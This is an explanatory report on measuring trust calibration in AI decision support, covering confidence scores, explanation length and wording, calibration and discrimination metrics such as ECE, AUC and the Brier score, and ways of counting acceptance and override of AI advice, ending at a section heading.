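# Measuring trust calibration between model confidence, explanation clarity and user trust in AI decision support

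## What does it mean for trust in an AI adviser to be calibrated?

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust or follow an automated adviser and how often the adviser is right. Researchers first studied it in autopilots and industrial control systems, and they now study it wherever software recommends and a person decides. For example, an AI system helping a doctor read a chest scan might show a diagnosis of pneumonia, a confidence of 80%, and a two-sentence explanation pointing to a cloudy patch in the left lung. The doctor can accept the diagnosis or override it with a different one.

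The 80% is the model's confidence, which is the probability, read from the model or stated in its output, that its answer is correct. The explanation gives reasons for the answer, and its clarity is how easily the doctor can understand them. Trust is her attitude or belief about how far she can depend on the system, and reliance is what she does with its advice. Her reliance may not match her trust. She may think poorly of the system but accept its diagnosis at the end of a long shift because checking takes time, or think highly of it but override it because she knows the patient. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), like most studies of AI advice, calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

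### Where the match can fail

For the model's 80% confidence to help the doctor, the number has to match how often the model is right, the explanation has to give her roughly the same impression as the number, and her own belief has to be close to the truth. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

A model's confidence doesn't match its accuracy if only 60 out of 100 diagnoses it marks as 80% certain are right. This is likely when patients differ from those in the model's training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system could confidently predict a low risk of cancer in an unfamiliar case, and a busy clinician could then stop considering alternatives.

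An explanation misrepresents a model's confidence when it sounds certain but that confidence is low. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented multiple-choice question. The model assigns a probability of 0.46 to its chosen answer, C. A user who sees the question and the explanation, but not that probability, estimates a 0.95 chance that C is correct. The correct answer is A. A clear explanation can read much the same whether the model's probability is 0.46 or 0.96, so clarity doesn't guarantee that readers learn how uncertain the model is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the same concern about fluent medical text, but calls it plausible and not directly tested in the studies it covers.

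A user's trust can also be miscalibrated when the system's confidence score and explanation are both accurate. Suppose the system is right in 80 of every 100 cases marked 80%, and the explanation makes clear that the diagnosis is likely but uncertain. A doctor who remembers one bad mistake from last month may still treat each diagnosis as no more reliable than a coin toss. A colleague may assume that the hospital would never have bought a system that makes mistakes, and stop reading the confidence score.

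Users can learn to correct for a model's miscalibrated confidence, so their trust can be well calibrated even when its confidence scores are not. For example, a doctor who has worked for a year with an overconfident model may have learned to treat its "80%" as about 60%. Researchers therefore cannot infer the calibration of the model's confidence scores from the calibration of users' trust, or vice versa.

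### Whole systems and single answers

A doctor's trust in an AI may concern the system as a whole, meaning how often she expects it to be right across her patients, or a single output, such as today's diagnosis of pneumonia. She can reasonably trust the system in general and doubt today's diagnosis because the scan is blurred. A published accuracy figure helps only with her general expectation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that such a figure does not show users which individual predictions are reliable, and that to judge those, they have to rely on confidence scores, explanations and their own sense of how the AI behaves.

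Trust can match an AI adviser's average accuracy without helping the user judge individual answers. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a doctor believes each answer is 80% likely to be right. She is perfectly calibrated because her belief matches the adviser's record. But she trusts the 20 wrong answers as much as the 80 correct ones, so she lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

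A user can also rank an adviser's answers perfectly and still trust the adviser much too little. Suppose a second doctor gives every correct answer a 60% chance of being right and every wrong answer a 50% chance. She rates each correct answer above each wrong one, but her average belief is 58% for an adviser that is right 80% of the time. If she overrides every answer she rates below 70%, she will reject all of its good advice.

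Because the two properties are independent, researchers measure them with separate statistics, commonly expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy) for calibration and AUC (the chance that a correct answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one) for discrimination. Both properties apply to models as well as people. A model that gives every diagnosis 80% confidence may be calibrated, but its score doesn't help the doctor choose which diagnoses to check. In *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) treat a model's discrimination as central to the problem. The title refers to how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

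### Origins in research on automation

The idea of calibrated trust predates current AI. The usual starting point is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which cites earlier work on the subject by Muir (1987) and by Lee and Moray (1994). The review begins with an accident in which the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a fault in the automated navigation system, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had named such overreliance misuse and such rejection disuse.

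Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their sequence of beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Workload, the operator's confidence in her own skill, or a lack of time to switch the automation on can affect whether trust leads to reliance. They therefore say that overtrust (trust that exceeds what the system can do) may lead to misuse and that distrust may lead to disuse, but they do not equate either pair.

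They also saw that calibration alone would not be enough, and described two other properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions or modes of a machine instead of the whole, and temporal specificity when it follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. The doctor who trusts the system but doubts it on a blurred scan shows temporal specificity. Researchers studying AI advice now use "discrimination" to mean something close to a combination of resolution and specificity, applied to single answers.

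In their account, people can base trust on an automated system's performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). A confidence score describes performance, while an explanation mostly describes process, so the user has to work out what the explanation implies about performance. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) make this point in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* and expect users to differ in how well they do this. For example, knowing that the model looked at a cloudy patch in the left lung is of limited use to someone who cannot judge how often such patches mean pneumonia.

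### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Two terms from psychology describe ways in which trust goes wrong, and writers on AI use both rather loosely. Automation bias, the older term, comes from aviation research, and studies of clinical decision support adopted it later. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the software marked nothing. It also produces commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, as when a doctor treats a healthy patient because the software reported pneumonia.

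Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias more broadly, as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The difference matters for measurement because Mosier's definition concerns how a person reached the decision, which a record of accepted advice does not show. A doctor who accepts the advice after studying the scan carefully and being misled by it leaves the same record as one who accepts it without looking at the scan. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which the user fails to consult readily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway.

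Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a statistical formula that predicts better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and traced it to how people react to mistakes. In their example, someone who leaves the usual route to work on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late will think little of it, but if a GPS device made the same bad call, many drivers would be reluctant to use it again in a similar situation. Their claim is about people who have seen an algorithm err. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), who argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, complain in a footnote that others cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general.

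Calibration compares trust in a machine with the machine's actual record, so it can't be measured by aversion or appreciation, which are preferences between a machine and a human. Someone who prefers a colleague's opinion to a bad algorithm's is averse in the everyday sense, but the preference is correct. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, concludes that neither aversion nor appreciation alone explains the evidence, since people underuse good systems and over-rely on deficient ones. It proposes calibrated reliance as the better way to think about trust in AI.

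### How studies have measured calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers on trust in automated systems and found 96 that tried to calibrate trust in the strict sense of relating it to what the system could do. The systems ranged from baggage screening to self-driving cars. Sixteen of the studies measured trust with an established questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale. Others used different scales, single questions written for the study, behaviour or, occasionally, eye-tracking and brain recordings. Researchers most often combined questionnaires with behaviour. Relating trust to capability was harder, and the survey found three approaches.

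The most common method was to compare groups. Some participants work with a highly reliable system and others with a less reliable one, and if the reliable system earns higher trust ratings, the researchers call trust calibrated. According to the survey, this method has a serious weakness because the result is only relative. For example, participants might rate a system that is right 90% of the time at 6 out of 7, and one that is right 60% of the time at 5. The order is correct, but these data can't show whether a 5 is too much trust for the weaker system. This matters in practice because some studies in the survey found that people do distinguish reliable from unreliable systems but still trust the unreliable ones too much and the reliable ones too little.

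Other studies correlated trust with capability as reliability varied. Wischnewski and colleagues prefer this method to comparing groups because it measures how closely trust follows capability. Merritt and colleagues, who used the method, warned that a person whose trust shifts a lot may be overreacting to small changes. Correlation also does not detect a constant error, so a user who always rates the system 15 percentage points too high gets a perfect score.

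Only 18 of the papers included a measure of how far behaviour departed from an ideal. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images. They could check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. The experimenters knew the aid's reliability, so they could define the right amount of delegation. Handing over 18 images would count as over-trust, and handing over 10 as under-trust. This method shows the direction of the error, but people may delegate to save effort, whatever they think of the aid, so it can establish only that their reliance is misplaced, not that their trust is.

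The underlying problem is that trust and accuracy are measured in different units. A score of 5 on a trust questionnaire has no equivalent in percentage of correct answers, and according to the survey, the two cannot be compared directly. Steyvers and colleagues ask users how likely an answer is to be correct, which puts belief and accuracy on the same scale but leaves out whatever else people mean by trust.

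The evidence also comes from a narrow range of settings. The survey found laboratory and online experiments but no field studies. Few of the experiments had expert participants, and just two papers were from medicine.

### Why higher trust is not the goal

Raising users' trust in an AI system, as designers often want to do, can help or harm depending on how accurate the system is and how much users already trust it. If a system is right 80% of the time and doctors act as though it were right half the time, raising their trust will probably improve their decisions. If the system is right 55% of the time and doctors already believe it is right 80% of the time, raising their trust does harm. Spillner and colleagues therefore describe the task as calibrating trust rather than maximising it.

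Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Wischnewski and colleagues give the examples of a system's reputation and human-like appearance, which may lead people to trust a system more without making it more reliable. They call this unwarranted trust and note that it could make unreliable systems look reliable. A well-written explanation can have the same effect if it impresses readers just as much when the advice is wrong.

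For this reason the survey excluded studies that only compared users' trust with and without an explanation. Its authors argue that nobody can judge whether the extra trust was appropriate without knowing how good the system was. This rule helps explain why the survey includes almost no medical studies, since many medical papers set out to raise trust regardless of what the system could do. The authors speculate that people generally under-trust automated systems in health care, in which case raising trust would be appropriate there. Confirming this would require comparing trust ratings with how often the systems are right.

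## How can a model's confidence be compared with what users believe?

To compare a model's confidence with its users' beliefs, a researcher needs to know the model's estimate of the probability that each answer is correct, a user's estimate of the same probability, and whether the answer is correct. The researcher can get the user's estimate by asking for it. The model's estimate is harder to determine because there are several ways to obtain it, and they often produce different numbers.

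### Ways to obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes its answer in small units of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1. The rescaled probability of the chosen letter is the model's confidence. For a longer answer, they can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length because each extra token makes the product smaller. This works badly when an answer has many acceptable wordings, since the probability of one wording is not the probability that the answer is correct.

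Researchers can also give the model the question and its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used this method for trivia questions with short written answers, and used the probabilities of the answer letters for multiple-choice questions.

Both methods require access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their leading models. But anyone can prompt a model to state a number such as "80%", or look at phrases such as "I am fairly sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the text, so they have to rely on stated numbers and hedging, whatever the token probabilities are.

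Different methods of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares them on the same ten-option questions, using models that were right 16% to 29% of the time. The models' stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The models studied have a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but the confidence they state depends on a different, almost unrelated signal. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity so that stated confidence followed the accuracy signal, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

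A model's stated confidence also depends on the prompt. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when the answers appeared to come from the user, and up to 60% when the same answers appeared to be their own.

A model and its reader may also attach different probabilities to the same phrase. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models tend to use negative phrases for higher probabilities than people do. A doctor who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will therefore tend to assume a lower risk than the model's estimate, even if that estimate is perfectly calibrated.

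### Calculating calibration error and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into groups, called bins, and measures how far the average confidence in each bin is from the share of answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\,\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\,\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, $\text{conf}_m$ is the model's average confidence in those answers, and $\text{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are right. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The same formula works for users, with their beliefs in place of the model's confidence.

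Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence, so each level can serve as a bin. Users then read its explanations and estimate how likely each answer is to be right.

| Number of answers | Share right | Model's confidence | Model's error | Users' belief | Users' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
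| 20 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The model's ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. The users' ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.235. The calibration gap is the difference between the two, 0.155. The users are furthest off on the answers the model was least confident about, because their belief hardly falls as its confidence drops.

AUC measures discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence:

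$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R\,N_W}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\,I(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(c_i = c_j)\,\right]$$

$N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the confidence in right answer $i$ and wrong answer $j$. The indicator $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In the example, 68 answers are right and 32 are wrong, which makes 2,176 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,060 pairs, and the two tie in 716. Counting each tie as half, the model's AUC is (1,060 + 358) / 2,176, or 0.65. The users' AUC is also 0.65, because they put the three groups in the same order as the model. The discrimination gap, which is the model's AUC minus the users', is therefore zero, even though the calibration gap is large.

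If the users had instead given every answer a 0.90 chance of being correct, their AUC would have fallen to 0.5, meaning they could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Yet their ECE would have improved slightly, from 0.235 to 0.22.

How ties are counted matters when people answer in round numbers. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so the example would score 0.49 instead of 0.65. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) counts each tie as half, as in the example above.

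A small calibration gap can also mean that the model and its users are wrong in the same way. If the model in the example had given 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, as its users did, the gap would be zero and both would have an ECE of 0.235. A model's stated confidence is often higher than its token probabilities, so a study that uses stated confidence may find a smaller gap even though users are no better informed. Researchers therefore need to report the model's and the users' calibration errors as well as the gap, and say how they obtained the model's confidence.

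### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Their average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic problems but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When the guess had to be within one year, their stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance was about 10%.

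In both people and models, accuracy falls much more than confidence as questions get harder, so overconfidence grows. Any figure for a model's overconfidence therefore applies only to the set of questions used to measure it.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.053. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated.

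Models tend to be worse calibrated on harder tests. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions, lists calibration error beside accuracy. When the test came out, models typically scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80 points. By autumn 2026 the leading model scored 55% with an error of 39 points, and the runner-up scored 46.5% with an error of 20. These errors are not ECE, because the calculation squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight. The organisers also chose questions that earlier models had failed, which makes a finding of overconfidence more likely.

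Khaitan and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. Its ECE was 0.513, but its AUC was 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician could have used its estimates to decide which problem to try first. However, the AUC rests on only nine successes, and the model was predicting whether it would find a proof rather than judging an answer it had already given.

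On easy questions, the same family of models looks well calibrated. In a chart-reading quiz reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 98%, and 97% of its answers were right. Gemini-3.1-Pro also averaged 98% confidence, but only 84% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 89% confidence and got 97% right. A user who learned what "98%" means from one of these models would misinterpret it from another.

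A model's confidence helps distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones, but only to a limited extent. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that AUC for models' confidence mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. It also simulates a model with an AUC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

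Users can rarely look up a model's calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They also cite evidence that training a raw language model to be a chat assistant worsens its calibration. One likely reason is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

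### What users infer from an explanation alone

None of these tests measured what users believed. Steyvers and colleagues measured both the model's confidence and users' confidence in the same answers. They recruited 301 participants online in the United States and used three models: GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini for trivia. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's own probability.

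In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' default explanations. The models' confidence had an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. The participants' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three, only slightly better than guessing. Their calibration was also worse than the models'. For GPT-3.5, ECE was 0.104 for the model and 0.264 for its readers, who mostly overestimated the answers' reliability.

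The choice of questions probably increased this overconfidence. The researchers sampled questions so that low, medium and high model confidence would be about equally common, which made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 63% of the selected trivia questions, compared with 85% of the full pool of 5,000. Participants who expected an ordinary mix of questions would have overestimated the model for that reason alone. This objection applies less to the AUC result, because overestimating every answer by the same amount doesn't change how a person ranks the answers.

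Participants who said they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging the answers. For GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of the questions on the subject right had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that may be due to chance. Participants rated their own knowledge, so this comparison doesn't show how physicists or doctors would have done.

### How length and wording change belief

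In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read responses that the researchers had varied in two ways. The wording expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"), and the explanation was long, short or missing. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. With no explanation, participants read only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]."

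Wording strongly affected the probabilities participants gave. For all three models, these were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Participants understood the phrases as expressions of uncertainty and adjusted their beliefs in the right direction.

Participants also trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and those with no explanation least, but the added length did not make their trust more accurate. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two. Participants seem to have treated length itself as a sign that an answer was right.

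However, shorter responses are not always better. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested whether people could catch a model's errors, which is different from how much they believed it. When the model was wrong, participants had an estimated 54% chance of answering correctly after a medium-length response, compared with 25% after a short one and 31% after a long one. Medium-length responses also gave the best results when the model was right, at 81%. A very short response may give readers too little to check, while a long one may persuade them or tire them out.

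### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Because participants responded to wording, Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low and "I am sure" only when it was high. They simulated this by selecting from responses already collected in the second experiment. For GPT-3.5, they counted a confidence of 0.65 or less as low and above 0.75 as high. If the model's confidence in an answer was 0.40, for example, they kept only the ratings of participants who had happened to read "I am not sure".

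| Model | Measure | Model's confidence | Users, default explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Users' calibration and discrimination improved for every model. For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap shrank from 0.160 to 0.046, and the discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar.

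The simulation probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers picked the best-performing cut-offs using the same ratings they then used to measure the improvement. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, users' ECE was 0.203 and their AUC was 0.649. Both are still better than with default explanations, but by a smaller margin than with the best cut-offs.

No participant used a system whose wording consistently followed its confidence, either. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more, or stop noticing them after many answers. A press release from the researchers' university (UC Irvine, 2025) says that developers can train models to write explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. The experiments make this plausible, but they tested prompts and selected ratings, and did not train a model.

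On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after rating the model's. Matched wording helped them tell when the model's answer was doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to find a better one. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, which was right 52% of the time, and 45% with PaLM2, which was right 47%. They gave the same answer as the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. The participants had no way to get more information, whereas a doctor who learns that a diagnosis is doubtful may be able to order another test or ask a colleague.

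The study tested old models, including GPT-3.5 from 2022 and PaLM2 from 2023, so their calibration figures can't be used to judge the models people use now. The effects of length and wording on people are more likely to last, because the researchers varied both deliberately and found the same pattern with all three models. The users' AUC of about 0.59 depends on both the users and the texts they read. A newer model that hedges when it is likely to be wrong could raise the AUC, and one that writes more persuasively could lower it, so researchers have to measure the discrimination gap again for each model.

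### Limits of expected calibration error

ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, but not its direction. If 70% of answers are right, users who give every answer a 90% chance of being right have an ECE of 0.2, and so do users who give every answer a 50% chance. Michael and colleagues therefore also calculate average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence.

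For GPT-4o mini, subtracting one ECE from the other made the model's confidence and users' beliefs look much closer than they were. ECE was 0.141 for the model and 0.165 for users who read its default explanations, a calibration gap of only 0.024. But the model was mostly underconfident. On a measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and these users scored 0.084. The model's and users' errors were similar in size but ran partly in opposite directions.

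The choice of bins can also change the result. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.62, of which 72% are right, and 50 with a confidence of 0.68, of which 58% are right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, its ECE is 0.10. With one bin from 0.6 to 0.7, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so its ECE is zero. Khaitan and colleagues used five bins, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ten, and Michael and colleagues ten plus a separate one for complete certainty, so small differences between their figures mean little.

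The Brier score doesn't require sorting answers into bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability given to each answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who gives every answer a 50% chance scores 0.25. In the example of 100 answers, the model scores 0.21 and its users score 0.265, so the users would have scored better by giving every answer a 50% chance. The score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so a poor result doesn't show which of the two is poor.

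ECE also needs many ratings from each person. A participant who rates 40 answers has only about four in each of ten bins. If she is perfectly calibrated and gives four answers a 75% chance of being right, exactly three will be right only 42% of the time. The rest of the time, chance alone gives that bin an error of at least 25 percentage points. Steyvers and colleagues therefore calculated AUC for each participant but ECE only for whole groups.

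A group figure can hide errors that cancel out. If one doctor says "80%" about answers that are right 95% of the time, and another says "80%" about the same number of answers that are right 65% of the time, their combined ECE is zero although neither is calibrated. For individuals, average belief minus the model's accuracy is more practical because it uses all 40 ratings at once. It can show that someone trusts the model too much overall, but not whether this happens on easy or hard cases.

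## What do acceptance and override rates show?

Acceptance and override rates measure what people do with an AI's advice, while asking them how likely an answer is to be right measures what they believe about it. A hospital can collect these rates without asking its doctors anything, because software can log each recommendation and each final diagnosis. However, very different behaviour can produce the same rate.

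Suppose a group of doctors decides whether each of 100 chest scans shows pneumonia. For each scan, they give their own answer, see an AI's answer without an explanation, and then give a final answer. The doctors' first answer and the AI's answer are both right for 52 scans and both wrong for 12. Only the AI is right for 28 scans, and only the doctors are right for 8. So the doctors are right 60% of the time on their own, and the AI is right 80%.

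The doctors keep their answer when the AI agrees with them. When it disagrees, they switch to its answer in 14 of the 28 cases where it is right and in 2 of the 8 where it is wrong. Their final answers are right in 52 + 14 + 6 = 72 cases.

### Four ways to count acceptance

The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the AI's advice. For these doctors it is 80%, but this isn't evidence of heavy reliance, because in 64 of the 80 matching cases they had already given the same answer as the AI before they saw its advice.

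The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that the final decision departs from. The doctors overrode 20 recommendations, which is 20% of all cases but 56% of the 36 disagreements, so researchers need to state which base they use. The override rate can match the AI's error rate even when most overrides are mistakes. Here both are 20% of all cases, but the doctors overrode 14 correct answers and only 6 wrong ones.

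The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, here 16 out of 36, or 44%. Because it leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start, it comes closer to measuring the AI's influence, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) defines the term this way but also uses it for switches as a share of all recommendations, which would be 16% here.

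Weight of advice is a similar measure for numerical estimates:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 10 days, the AI predicts 6, and she revises her estimate to 7, she has moved three of the four days towards the advice, so the weight is 0.75. The weight is the same whether the patient goes home after 6 days or 10, so it doesn't measure whether the change improved her estimate. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Campagner and colleagues write the formula with absolute values, which would also give 0.75 to a doctor who moved away from the advice, from 10 days to 13. For yes-or-no answers, the weight is 1 if the doctor switches to the AI's answer and 0 if she doesn't, so the average weight across cases where they first disagreed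 is the fraction in which she switched.

### The eight possible outcomes

To judge whether following the AI was a good idea, researchers need to know whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong. This gives eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes three ways of labelling them, which it calls the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The table adds the number of cases from the example.

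| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 14 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
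| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 52 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

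The traditional view defines over-reliance and under-reliance without considering the first decision, which people make before they see the AI's advice. The doctors finish with the wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, so their over-reliance is 70%. Yet in 12 of those 14 cases, they had made the same mistake before they saw the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call this the main problem with the traditional view, because without a first decision nobody can distinguish reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway.

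The appropriateness view, from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), labels only the four combinations in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. If a doctor and the AI both say "pneumonia" and she keeps her answer, an observer can't tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she instead changes her answer to "no", she has followed neither the AI nor her own first judgment.

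However, an AI that confirms a doctor's wrong diagnosis may stop her from ordering another test. The appropriateness view leaves out agreements, including the 12 cases in which this could have happened.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, developed the dominance view, which labels all eight combinations by whether the result was beneficial or detrimental. Its terms can confuse readers who know the traditional ones. A doctor who replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one shows "beneficial over-reliance", although most other researchers use "over-reliance" only for mistakes.

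All three views work best for yes-or-no questions. When there are more than two possible answers, a doctor and an AI can disagree and both be wrong. For example, a doctor might diagnose bronchitis and the AI might predict pneumonia when the patient has heart failure. If the doctor then changes her diagnosis to pneumonia, the switch fraction includes that change, but the appropriateness view has no label for it.

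### Why researchers ask for a first decision

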